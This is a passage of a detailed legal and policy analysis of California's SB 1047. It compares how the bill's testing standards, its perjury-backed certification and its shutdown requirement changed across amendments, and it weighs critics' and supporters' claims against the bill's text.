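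Supporters were sometimes just as imprecise. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill at length and complained about misconceptions, but its own analysis, which called the requirements "not onerous", also described the original developer as "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model until someone else had fine-tuned it past the threshold. The text under discussion required only reasonable assurance, but critics who read the analysis had some excuse for repeating the word "guarantee".

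### The immaturity of testing

Andreessen Horowitz, Andrew Ng and a group of researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) raised the more serious objection, which did not depend on the word "prove". They all argued that methods for testing AI models were too immature for a developer to know when it had met the standard.

In an open letter quoted by Brookings, the Caltech researchers called the degree of confidence that critics thought the bill required "virtually impossible". When they released the letter, the bill asked for reasonable assurance and expressly excluded full and practical certainty, so the claim was false as a description of the bill's text. But Brookings accepted much of the technical point, agreeing that the capabilities of leading language models were difficult to draw out fully and that the industry was still working out how to do it.

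If testers ask a model a thousand times for help with a biological weapon and get nothing useful, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A better prompt, a new software tool or a small amount of fine-tuning might produce a different answer. In 2024, nobody had an accepted method for turning those thousand failures into a probability of catastrophic misuse. AI developers had nothing comparable to the load calculations and long record of collapses that engineers can use to certify a bridge.

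Before August, the bill's wording made this problem worse. A protocol had to identify specific tests that "would be sufficient" to meet the standard, and the spring versions also required it to identify the results that would be sufficient. A developer could begin training before passing those tests, but it first had to write down what would count as passing, which experts had not agreed on at the time.

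Official guidance could have filled some of the gap. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz expected this guidance to extend NIST's standards and draw on industry best practices. But the first company to train above 10^26 FLOP would have had few comparable developers to copy practices from. Under the 5 June text, the Division also had until 1 July 2026 to publish its guidance on the benchmarks for the exemption.

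The August amendments addressed part of the objection. A protocol now had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model and its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Developers no longer had to say which tests would be enough to determine this.

### The reply from negligence law

Supporters replied that the law already uses standards of this kind. The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of existing laws relevant to the bill included section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". The section does not specify precautions, such as how often a shopkeeper must mop the floor. Courts decide what care was required by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. Brookings argued that this duty already applied to AI developers and that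 the bill largely clarified what it meant for frontier models.

The final text gave courts four things to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

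Earlier versions had a similar list, but only as a basis for model jury instructions that the state's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the courts, could choose to adopt.

The comparison with other developers largely answers the Caltech objection. If no test existed for a particular danger, no other developer's protocol would have included one, and a court would have had trouble faulting a developer for leaving it out. Immature science would therefore have lowered the legal standard for every developer. That should worry supporters more than opponents, because if a few companies all tested badly, each would have looked careful compared with the others.

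The reply has limits, because a company could not have learned from precedents about ladders and wet floors how many experts should try to extract weapons advice from a model, or for how long. An ordinary negligence case also starts with an injury, whereas SB 1047 would have required a developer to judge the risk and document its tests even if nothing ever went wrong. A company could have met the standard without being sure that a court would agree. Any estimate of how much that uncertainty would have added to legal fees or delayed releases is a prediction.

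### One model under all three standards

Suppose a company meets the duties that apply before training, then spends $250 million training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its testers spend three months trying to get dangerous help with biological weapons from the finished model and fail, but they cannot rule out that someone who fine-tuned it on specialist data would succeed.

Under the 16 April text, the company could not have claimed the exemption. The bill's definition of hazardous capabilities covered those that only fine-tuning would reveal, and a company whose testers "cannot rule out" such a capability has not reasonably excluded it. But the company had trained its model lawfully and could still release it with reasonable safeguards if no unreasonable risk remained. It would probably have met that condition by selling access through its own servers, where it could refuse suspicious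 fine-tuning requests. Publishing the model's weights would have been harder to justify, since anyone could then fine-tune a copy. Brookings cites an estimate that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

If the same company had claimed the exemption before training because it expected a weaker model, its doubts about fine-tuning might have shown that the claim was a mistake. It would then have had to report the error within 30 days after training ended and stop operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

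Under the 5 June text, the remaining doubt would not by itself have ruled out the exemption. If the company had hired experts to fine-tune the model for this purpose and they had failed too, it would have had a good argument that it had reasonable assurance and so qualified. If it had tested only the unmodified model, it would have had little basis for any assurance about modified copies.

By 3 July the bill no longer included the exemption, and the company needed reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Foley & Lardner pointed out that the ban on risky releases covered commercial and public use but did not mention private use, so it was unclear whether the company could use a model in-house before it had that assurance. The final text settled this by covering any use other than training, evaluation and legal compliance.

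Under the final text, the outcome would have depended mostly on what the company had done about fine-tuning. Its protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of later modification, so a company that ignored those risks would have broken the rules even if its model was harmless. A company that tested modified copies as thoroughly as its competitors did, kept records and added sensible safeguards would probably have shown reasonable care, even if it still had doubts.

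However, the final bill's ban on release applied whenever there was "an unreasonable risk", with no mention of care, so a careful company could in theory have broken it. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the company could have known at the time, but the Legislature did not say so.

The other complication is the definition of a covered model derivative. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which excluded the cheap modifications that worried the company's testers. The company still could not safely have ignored those modifications, because the duty to assess later modifications had no minimum cost.

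## The certification under penalty of perjury and the prison claim

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have required AI companies to make some of their safety statements under penalty of perjury. Knowingly making a false statement under penalty of perjury is a crime, even if the signer never takes an oath. Opponents claimed that people could therefore go to prison for being wrong about what an AI model might do. No version of the bill made that a crime. But supporters usually replied that only an intentional lie could be perjury, which overlooked a rule in California's Penal Code about people who vouch for things they haven't checked.

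### Which statements carried the penalty

In the spring versions of the bill, a developer that claimed the limited duty exemption before training had to file a certificate giving its reasons. A developer whose finished model qualified for the exemption after testing had to file one with its test methods and results. Every developer without an exemption had to certify each year that it had complied with the bill.

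In the California Legislature's 8 April text of the bill, only the certificate filed before training, not the annual certification, carried the penalty of perjury. A reader could easily have missed this because, in the official summary at the top of the bill, the sentence about expanding the crime of perjury came right after the description of the annual certification.

The Senate added the missing words on 16 April. The California Legislature's text of that date has "under penalty of perjury" in all three places.

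| Document | 8 April | 16 April and 5 June | 3 July | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption certificate before training | Penalty of perjury | Penalty of perjury | Gone | Gone |
| Exemption certificate after training | No perjury wording | Penalty of perjury | Gone | Gone |
| Annual certification | No perjury wording | Penalty of perjury | Penalty of perjury | No perjury wording |

The April change exposed more people to possible prosecution. Under the 8 April text, a company had to sign under penalty of perjury only if it claimed the exemption. From 16 April, every developer of a covered model had to sign a certification under that penalty. On 5 June the California Legislature went slightly further, rewording the certificate due after training so that it seemed to apply even to a developer whose model had failed to qualify for the exemption.

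When the Assembly dropped the exemption later in June, it also removed both exemption certificates but kept the annual certification. In its summary of the amended bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the annual certification as a duty that lasted as long as the model remained in commercial or public use.

### Who signed, and what they signed

The company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign the annual certification. The Legislature never specified who should sign the exemption certificates. In either case, the engineers who built the model would have signed nothing, so they would have made no statement that could be perjury. Much of the public argument was unclear about this. A "developer" in the bill was usually a company, but most people who read about developers going to jail will picture a programmer.

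Under the 16 April text, the annual certification had to cover:

- the company's compliance with the bill's safety duties;
- the nature and size of any hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, with the results of the tests for them;
- the risk that following the safety and security protocol would not be enough to prevent harm;
- any other information that the Frontier Model Division asked for.

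The officer therefore did not have to swear that the model was safe. The third item required the company to describe how its safeguards might fail, so an officer with doubts could comply by writing them down. An officer risked perjury by hiding doubts or claiming tests that nobody had run.

The certification went to the Frontier Model Division, which the April text placed inside the state's Department of Technology. The Division had to review the certifications each year, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General about possible violations of the bill. It had no power to arrest or charge anyone. Only a county district attorney or the Attorney General could have brought a perjury case, and a jury would have decided it.

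### What a prosecutor would have had to prove

Section 118 of the Penal Code defines the crime. A person who certifies something under penalty of perjury commits perjury by willfully stating as true a material matter that the person knows to be false. California's standard criminal jury instructions split this into elements, and the prosecutor has to prove each of them beyond a reasonable doubt:

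- The signer stated that the information was true while knowing that it was false.
- The information was material, meaning that it would probably have influenced the official process it was meant for.
- The signer knew that the statement was under penalty of perjury.
- The signer intended to state something false.
- The signer delivered the document to someone else, intending that person to take it as true.

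A defendant who actually believed the statement is not guilty, even if the belief was mistaken. Section 118 also bars a conviction when the only proof that the statement was false is one witness who contradicts the defendant. A former employee's testimony that the tests had failed would not have been enough without supporting evidence, such as test logs or emails.

Under section 126 of the Penal Code, the sentence for perjury is two, three or four years, which most defendants would serve in a county jail. The "four years" that opponents often mentioned was the maximum.

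Supporters skipped section 125, which treats an unqualified statement of something the signer does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the signer knows to be false. This covers an officer who writes "we ran every test in the protocol" without knowing whether anyone did, but not one who writes "the head of testing told me that we ran every test", provided the conversation took place. Under section 125, ignorance is no excuse, but an honest belief is still protected.

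According to Brookings, prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove. Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who supported the bill, made the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. Neither gave figures. Perjury charges might also have been more likely than usual after an AI catastrophe, when investigators would have had an unusually strong reason to read a technology executive's signed certificate. Brookings also noted a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury clause aggressively.

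### Three certificates

Suppose the bill is already law in May 2024, and a company plans a model that it honestly expects to score below an exempt rival on every relevant benchmark. Its chief technology officer signs an exemption certificate that includes the engineers' reasons. Training goes better than expected, the model beats the rival, and later tests reveal a hazardous capability.

This is not perjury, because the officer believed the forecast. The bill also required the certificate to specify the basis for the company's conclusion, and that basis was true, because the engineers did expect a weaker model. A prosecutor might argue under section 125 that the officer made a flat statement about how an untrained model will perform, which nobody can know. The officer would have a good answer, since the bill asked for a forecast and any reader of the certificate would have understood it as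 one. The bill's good-faith clause would separately have protected a company that reported the error in time. The result would change if the engineers had warned the officer that the model would probably beat the rival, because the officer would then have signed a forecast he or she did not believe.

A company without an exemption has a protocol that requires outside experts to fine-tune the model and try to bring out dangerous abilities. The team skips that step to meet a deadline. The chief technology officer never opens the test report but certifies that the company has complied with every requirement.

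This could be perjury under section 125, although the officer never learned that the statement was false. The outcome would depend on what the officer believed and why. If the head of testing had said the work was complete, the officer could claim an honest belief. That defence would be weak if nobody had said anything and the officer had signed because the form was due. A qualifying phrase would have helped, but the Division had the power to prescribe the certificate's format, and the Legislature did not specify whether the form had to allow one.

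In one hypothetical case, outside experts report that the fine-tuned model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen more lethal. The officer reads the report, then certifies that testing found no hazardous capabilities.

This is the clearest case of perjury, because the officer knew the truth and stated the opposite on the point that mattered most to the Division. A more careful officer might write only true sentences and leave the pathogen out. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury under the federal statute, and a defendant in California could make a similar argument. It would probably fail here, because the officer also certified compliance with a section of the bill that required the company to report its test results, and leaving the result out would have made that certification false.

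### The claim in its successive wordings

In the month the bill appeared, Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety "would be guilty of a felony", whether or not that person had any part in the harm. Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the article, and Ball replied a week later in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. He complained that Mowshowitz had ignored the perjury clause, and repeated that anyone who called a model safe, "if they are incorrect, risks four years in jail".

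Ball then raised the main objection to his own claim. He understood perjury usually to require "knowingly false testimony", asked how an uncertain claim about the future could qualify, and suggested that the provision might not stand. But he decided to read the bill as written. The bill used the word "perjury", which the Penal Code already defined as requiring knowledge, so his claim was false even on a literal reading. He was right that the exemption certificate carried a criminal penalty, and in February the bill had no good-faith clause that might have reassured him.

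Some critics' descriptions of the penalty matched the bill's text. On 5 April, CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, listed "potentially criminal liability" among the bill's harsh penalties and pointed to the perjury clause. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, noted that perjury could lead to fines and jail time. Its main objection was that the requirement was vague, because developers would have to swear that they had taken "appropriate" protections against misuse when leading researchers disagreed about what those were.

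Vague duties would have worried anyone who had to sign the certification, but they would also have made perjury harder to prove. If experts disagree in good faith about what a duty requires, an officer who adopts a reasonable reading and certifies compliance with it is not saying something they know to be false.

Other critics claimed that the bill would criminalize AI research itself, not just false certification. In the most extreme version, which Brookings quotes without naming its author, the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could imprison developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. From the New World's *Block SB 1047* made the milder claim that the Division's officials would have "broad powers to direct criminal liability". Both claims were false under the bill's text. The Division could add to what a certification had to contain, which gave it some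 influence over what an officer had to sign. But it could not prosecute anyone or create a crime, and training a model did not require a sworn statement about the signer's thoughts.

Wiener (2024) answered early versions of the claim in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* on 20 May. He wrote that the bill's only criminal penalties were for perjury, which meant "intentionally lying to the government", and added, "No one gets convicted of perjury for honest mistakes." He also wrote that the bill did not threaten anyone with prison "based on the training or deployment of any models".

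The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, quoted only part of Wiener's position. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* objected that he denied any threat of prison although the bill plainly required certification under penalty of perjury. But his denial covered only training and deployment, and the same letter acknowledged the perjury clause. The page also claimed that developers would have to imagine every bad outcome from anyone's use of their tool, and that failing at this impossible task "could result in being charged with perjury". That was false under the bill's text. The page quotes the 5 June wording of the exemption, which developers did not have to claim, and a developer who fails to imagine a misuse has not knowingly lied about it.

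The same page reprints an example Ball gave in *The Orange County Register*. An attacker with poor English uses a chatbot to write a professional-looking email, tricks staff at a wastewater plant into giving up their passwords, and breaks in with his own malicious code. Ball suggested that the AI company might face a perjury investigation and compared this to prosecuting Ford because someone robbed a bank in a Mustang.

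To prove perjury, a prosecutor would need a statement in the company's certificate that the signer knew was false. Suppose the certificate stated that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. The email would disprove that only if the model had made it significantly easier to cause at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, and a fluent email would rarely do that. Even if it had, the signer would have had to know it in advance. Ball wrote only that companies "might be investigated", a prediction that is hard to rule out because an investigation can start without good grounds. The Ford comparison doesn't fit, because the crime in the bill was lying to the state and Ford had told no lie about the Mustang.

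In its introduction to an interview with Midha published on 19 June, Andreessen Horowitz warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency "could land a developer in jail for perjury", which was true if the misrepresentation was deliberate. In the interview, Midha attacked the idea of criminal liability for developers "when downstream users do something bad", and predicted that no rational founder or researcher would "risk jail time" to advance the field. But no provision of the bill made a developer criminally liable for what a user did.

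Y Combinator made the false claim most directly in its June letter, warning that the perjury clause could put people who write AI software in jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill's text at the time was the 5 June or 20 June version, depending on the letter's exact date, and the claim was false under both.

In his reply of 1 July, Wiener called the prison claim "categorically false" and a scare tactic. He wrote that perjury required an intentional lie, and that "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." He was right that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions and harm caused by a model would not be perjury. But his definition was slightly too narrow, because an officer who carelessly vouched for tests that nobody had run might commit perjury without telling what most people would call an intentional lie.

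The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a more careful criticism in *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance*. It worried that officials might arbitrarily decide which mistakes were honest, and that fear of this would make developers cautious. Officials could not have decided this alone, since a conviction needed a jury. But a prosecutor who disbelieved an honest officer could still have brought charges, and an acquittal would have come only after a long and expensive case.

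### Other forms signed under the same penalty

Supporters often pointed out that the penalty is routine. Wiener compared the certification to a driver's licence application and a tax return. Alexander wrote that, as a doctor, he certified about half his daily paperwork under penalty of perjury, including medical leave forms, and did not go to jail when a diagnosis was wrong. He described the phrase as the government's way of putting people "on the honor system".

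These comparisons answer the claim that the phrase turns mistakes into crimes, but they are a weaker answer to the complaint that the certification would be hard to sign. A driver's licence form asks mainly for facts the applicant already knows, such as an address. A federal tax return is more complicated, but the taxpayer declares it true "to the best of my knowledge and belief", and SB 1047 had no such phrase. The medical leave form is the closest match, because a doctor who certifies that a patient will need six weeks off is making a professional forecast. But doctors have long experience of making such forecasts, while in 2024 nobody had much experience of estimating whether a safety protocol would prevent a catastrophe.

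In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that, to its knowledge, software developers had never before had to certify the risks of their products to a government under penalty of perjury. That may well be true, but other executives sign comparable documents. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies, including software companies, have had to certify their financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. The firm also complained that developers would have to certify risks "even before those products are made commercially available". This was out of date, because it described the exemption certificate filed before training, which the Assembly had removed in June. The annual certification applied to models already in use.

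### The narrower argument about honest officers

The rest of the firm's argument on this point, in its letter of 2 August, was much better than the one in its June interview. Andreessen Horowitz accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury required purposeful conduct, and added that the precise standard was "willfulness", which it defined as being willing to commit the act and knowing the facts in question. That definition still required knowledge, so it did little to help the firm. Section 125 would have been a stronger point, but the letter did not mention it.

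The firm objected mainly to what the certification had to contain. An officer had to describe the size of the harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable", and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. Officers would have to make judgments about events that had never happened, choosing which risks to include and how to describe them. The firm feared that they could be prosecuted for leaving out a dire consequence, "regardless of likelihood".

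This last step was false under the bill's text. The certification, as the firm itself quoted it, covered harms that a model might *reasonably* cause, so an officer could leave out a far-fetched one. An officer who left out a serious risk because he or she sincerely thought it negligible would also have held an honest belief.

But a law can deter people it would never convict. A chief technology officer deciding whether to sign would have faced a small chance of a criminal investigation and gained nothing personally by signing. Some would have delayed a release, asked for more legal advice or pressed for a cautious decision when the evidence did not require one. Any estimate of how many would have done so is a prediction, and the firm offered no evidence for one. The effect would not have been purely harmful, since the bill's supporters wanted a senior person to hesitate before signing.

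The firm also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certifications less informative. The incentives support this prediction, because an officer might face prosecution for leaving out a known danger but would face no penalty for adding twenty remote ones. The Division had to publish summaries of what it received, and if the certifications all listed the same forty risks, the public would have learned little about which models were dangerous.

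To support this, the letter cited a 2021 study of financial disclosure rules by Joost Impink and colleagues in the journal *Abacus*. It found that, above a certain level, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The study doesn't address criminal penalties, so it supports the claim that padding does harm but not the claim that a perjury clause causes padding.

The letter also argued, less convincingly, that startups would need expensive outside counsel while large companies have "armies of lawyers." A startup without a covered model would have had nothing to certify. For one that had trained a covered model from scratch, even a $1 million legal bill would have been at most 1 percent of the model's computing cost.

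Finally, the firm warned that vague laws with criminal penalties may be unconstitutional. Courts do require more clarity from criminal laws than from civil ones. However, the crime here was perjury, which California had long defined, and the vague terms were in the duties that an officer certified compliance with. A court might still have worried about the combination, but the Assembly avoided the question by removing the penalty.

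### The August removal

The Assembly removed the perjury wording in its August amendments. In the Legislature's final text, the developer sends the Attorney General a "statement of compliance" signed by the same senior officer as before, and the word "perjury" no longer appears in the bill's official summary. Anyone who cited the clause as part of the bill after 22 August, when the Legislature published the last amendments, was out of date.

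The statement still had to cover the harms that the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would fail. The final text also required a description of how the officer had checked compliance, including what the officer had read, what tests supported the statement and how to contact any outside party the company had relied on. The 5 June version did not require this description. An officer who had reviewed nothing would have had to say so or make up a review, so the final text dealt with careless signing more directly than the perjury clause had.

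The consequences of a false statement became less clear. Brookings said the change replaced perjury with California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. The final text has no specific penalty for a false statement of compliance. The Attorney General could have sued on the ground that a false statement violated the bill's requirements, but the largest civil penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

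Two provisions addressed false statements. One prohibited a developer from making false or materially misleading statements about its safety and security protocol, but only "in a manner that violates" competition law or some other state law, so it mostly prohibited what was already illegal. The other prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports, and violations were subject to a civil penalty. The bill had no equally plain prohibition for the officer who signed the statement of compliance.

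A deliberate lie might still have been a crime under other laws, which the bill left in force. Section 115 of the Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. Whether a statement of compliance would count as an instrument is uncertain. A prosecutor would again have had to prove that the signer knew it was false.

Brookings thought that removing the perjury provision might make little practical difference, since perjury convictions were rare. Some opponents welcomed the change but repeated the old description of the bill. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* conceded that the amended bill had improved on criminal liability, but described the earlier versions as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models". No version of the bill made publishing a model a crime. A researcher who published one could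 have committed perjury only by also signing a false certificate about it.

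## The shutdown requirement and the claim that open models would be banned

Many opponents argued that SB 1047 would have stopped companies from publishing the weights of their largest models. They relied on two arguments and often merged them.

The shutdown argument was that a company can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so if the bill required the company to be able to do that, it could never release the weights. The misuse argument was that a company would be responsible for harm other people did with modified copies, so releasing the weights might violate the bill's safety standard even without a shutdown requirement.

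In a statement quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that every model would need a built-in way to be shut down, and that developers could be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". According to Wiener, Y Combinator's June letter warned that the "kill switch" and the safety evaluations together could amount to "a de facto ban on open-source AI development".

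The arguments should be judged separately because the Legislature treated them differently. It narrowed the shutdown requirement so that it no longer covered downloaded copies, but it kept developers partly responsible for modified copies.

### Whose copies a developer had to be able to stop

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The dispute was about the definition of "full shutdown", which changed three times.

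In the 8 April text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), a full shutdown meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". The bill defined "person" to include any individual or company. Nearly every computer belongs to some person, so the phrase, read literally, excluded almost none, and a developer would have had to be able to stop copies on strangers' laptops. The drafters may have meant only computers held by the person who had the shutdown duty, but the bill didn't include that limit.

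The shutdown duty continued after training began, until the model qualified for the exemption. A company that published the weights of a model without an exemption would have lost the ability to shut it down, which the bill required it to keep. A company with an exemption had no shutdown duty and could publish the weights. The text in April and May was unclear, but the shutdown duty could fairly be read as banning the open release of covered models that had no exemption.

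Legislative staff had read the duty just as broadly. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April described a "kill switch" that could stop a covered model and all its copies and derivatives "on all computers and storage devices", without limiting whose computers those were.

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with "nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". It also excluded any model received under a non-discretionary licence that the parties had not negotiated separately. Open-weight models usually come with a standard licence that anyone can accept, so their copies fell within this exception. MultiState described the change as a response to supporters of open models, who feared that only closed models could comply.

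The Chamber complained that the exception was too hard to interpret. The wording was clumsy, but the Chamber also misquoted it, describing a licence "not created by the licensor" instead of one "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis".

Licences that restricted large companies were a harder case. Meta's licence for Llama 3 let most people use the model on standard terms, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse. If a covered model had come with similar terms, a copy held by one of those companies would have fallen outside the exception. Companies of that size often train their own models or run large clusters, so Meta would probably have needed the ability to stop that copy. Under the bill's text, the claim that the shutdown duty banned open release was false for everyone who used the standard terms.

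The Assembly rewrote the definition again on 20 June. A full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following":

1. a covered model's training;
2. "a covered model";
3. every derivative that was under a developer's control.

The privacy committee, which drafted the change, explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model. It also said the shutdown requirement no longer covered derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

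But the second item did not mention control. A critic could argue that, because the Assembly had required control in the third item, a developer had to be able to stop a covered model wherever it was running.

The best answer to that argument is the bill's definition of a derivative, which included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A file someone else downloaded is such a copy, so it fell under the third item and counted only if the developer controlled it. If it also fell under the second item, the limit in the third would have had no effect on unmodified copies, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make words pointless. The better reading was therefore that developers had no duty to shut down copies downloaded by others, but the opposite reading was still reasonable.

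In August the Assembly removed the doubt by changing the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer". It also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following", so a developer could no longer argue that it only needed to be able to stop its own training run. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text, explains that other people's copies of a released model are not under the developer's control and that the shutdown requirement does not apply to them.

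| Text in print | Copies the developer had to be able to stop | "The shutdown duty bans open release" |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | All copies held by "a person" | Fair reading of unclear text, for models without an exemption |
| 5 June | Copies held by an original developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences | False on the text for standard licences |
| 20 June and 3 July | "A covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Fair reading of unclear text, but the weaker one |
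| Late August onwards | Only models and derivatives the developer controls | Out of date |

Brookings wrote that versions of the bill before 20 June "unambiguously required developer control". That was roughly true of the 5 June version, which was current for about two weeks, but not of the spring versions.

### Li's op-ed and a16z's letter

Fei-Fei Li published her *Fortune* essay against the bill (2024) on 6 August, when the 3 July text was the current version. She wrote that the bill required every model above a certain threshold to include a "kill switch" by which "the program can be shut down at any time". She argued that developers would hesitate to build on a downloaded program if they feared someone would delete it.

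Li's claim that the requirement applied to every covered model was a fair reading of the unqualified second item. Her fear of deletion had less support, because a full shutdown meant stopping a model rather than erasing it, and the bill did not require a company to be able to erase files on other people's computers. The July text did let a court order a developer to shut down or delete a covered model. Startups that used the model through the developer's servers could then have lost access, but the order would not have removed downloaded copies.

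Brookings listed claims about the kill switch among the four most significant misrepresentations of the bill, but it judged Li's version "more ambiguous" than the others. It noted that the June amendment, made before she wrote, had limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer," but that the phrase "a covered model" seemed to include models a company had already released.

Others were more certain that Li was wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often writes about AI, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version of the bill, the requirement did not apply to open-source models "once they are out of the original developer's control". His reading was better than Li's, but the bill's wording was less clear than his reply suggested. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also published a rebuttal in *Fortune* (2024), nine days after Li's essay.

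Andreessen Horowitz made the same argument more precisely in its letter of 2 August, which disputed Wiener's assurance that the shutdown provision applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm argued that this limit applied only to derivatives, and that the requirement covered all other covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not".

The firm had found a real flaw in the drafting, and the August amendment fixed it as the firm's objection implied. But the firm's letter did not mention that the definition counted unmodified copies as derivatives, although it quoted the next item in that definition. The firm also acknowledged that courts turn to legislative history when a law is ambiguous. The bill's history included the privacy committee's statement that it required shutdown capabilities only for models that developers "themselves control", which would have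 counted against the firm's reading.

The letter then claimed that all models would need a kill switch, because a developer can't know before training whether a model will be covered. This was false under the bill's text. By August, coverage depended on the amount of computing power used and its price at the start of training, and developers plan both before an expensive run. A company planning to use 10^25 FLOP would know that its model was far below the threshold. The objection would have been stronger in April, when a model could also be covered because of its expected performance.

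NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, went further and predicted that no one would develop open-source AI because "competitors could shut down their work". This could have been true only under the literal reading of the spring text, which would have required the company that trained the original model to be able to shut down copies its rivals had built on.

### What the switch would have been

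The phrase "kill switch" suggests code hidden inside a model. Andreessen Horowitz interpreted it that way, comparing kill switches to backdoors in encryption and warning that hackers could exploit them.

The bill did not specify a shutdown method, and a company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't need such code. It can stop the programs that run the model, cut off customers' access and halt any training in progress. Someone who broke into its systems might be able to do the same, but that risk exists with or without a law. The comparison with backdoors would fit only if companies had to control copies on other people's machines, a reading that the June amendments made unlikely and the August amendments ruled out.

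Operators of large computing clusters had a separate duty that did apply to other people's models. Under the bill's final text, when a customer used computing power sufficient to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. A cloud provider could therefore have cut off service to a large company running a downloaded open model on a rented cluster. The duty would not have affected a student running a model at home or a startup renting a few machines.

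The final text also required developers, when carrying out a shutdown, to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital network or power company might depend on the model, and switching it off suddenly could cause harm.

### Responsibility for modified copies

The amendments that settled the shutdown question largely failed to address the misuse argument. In its September summary of the debate, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported Wiener's view that the bill reflected the open-source community's concerns, partly because the amendments had limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer". The amendments did limit some of the duties this way, but not the most important ones.

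| Duties limited to derivatives the developer controls | Duties that also covered other people's derivatives |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Testing for the risks of later modification |
| Full shutdown | Reasonable care to put safeguards in place before release |
| Reporting safety incidents | The ban on release if there was an unreasonable risk |

This responsibility dated from the 8 April text, which required a developer without an exemption to take reasonable steps, before release, to prevent anyone from using its model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. The developer also had to set "reasonable requirements" for people who built derivatives. The bill then had no rule for passing responsibility to someone who had changed the model heavily. Brookings noted that under the 16 May version, a second company could alter the model indefinitely without taking over the liability.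 The fine-tuning thresholds that the Assembly added in June fixed this only for very large modifications.

The June amendments, which weakened the shutdown argument, slightly strengthened the misuse argument by making the ban on dangerous releases clearer. Under the 5 June text, a developer had to "refrain" from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Citing Merriam-Webster's definition of the word, the privacy committee concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release such a model, and it changed the wording to "shall not".

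In August, by contrast, the Assembly narrowed the restriction on release. The June wording had banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The Assembly changed this to "will cause or materially enable". The change helped developers of open models, because almost any capable model can contribute something to a crime, and the final text required a significant contribution.

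Li also argued in her essay that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold liable "the party responsible and the original developer". Under the bill's text, this was false if she meant that the developer would automatically be liable, because a developer would be liable only if it had failed in one of its own duties. She was right that both the developer and the person who misused the model could be liable.

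### A group that strips the safeguards

Suppose a company spends $200 million training a covered model. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, then publishes the weights. Five people download a copy, spend a few hundred dollars on further training that removes the refusals, and use the modified model to help plan an attack that causes mass casualties.

The five people have committed serious crimes under existing laws, which SB 1047 would have left in force. They would have had no duties under the bill because they did not do the initial training of a covered model. The company would not have broken the shutdown requirement, because the final text did not require it to be able to shut down their copy.

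The remaining question is whether the company should have released the model. The bill's definition of a post-training modification explicitly included "removing safeguards", so the company had to plan its tests for that possibility, despite the gap in the final definition of a derivative.

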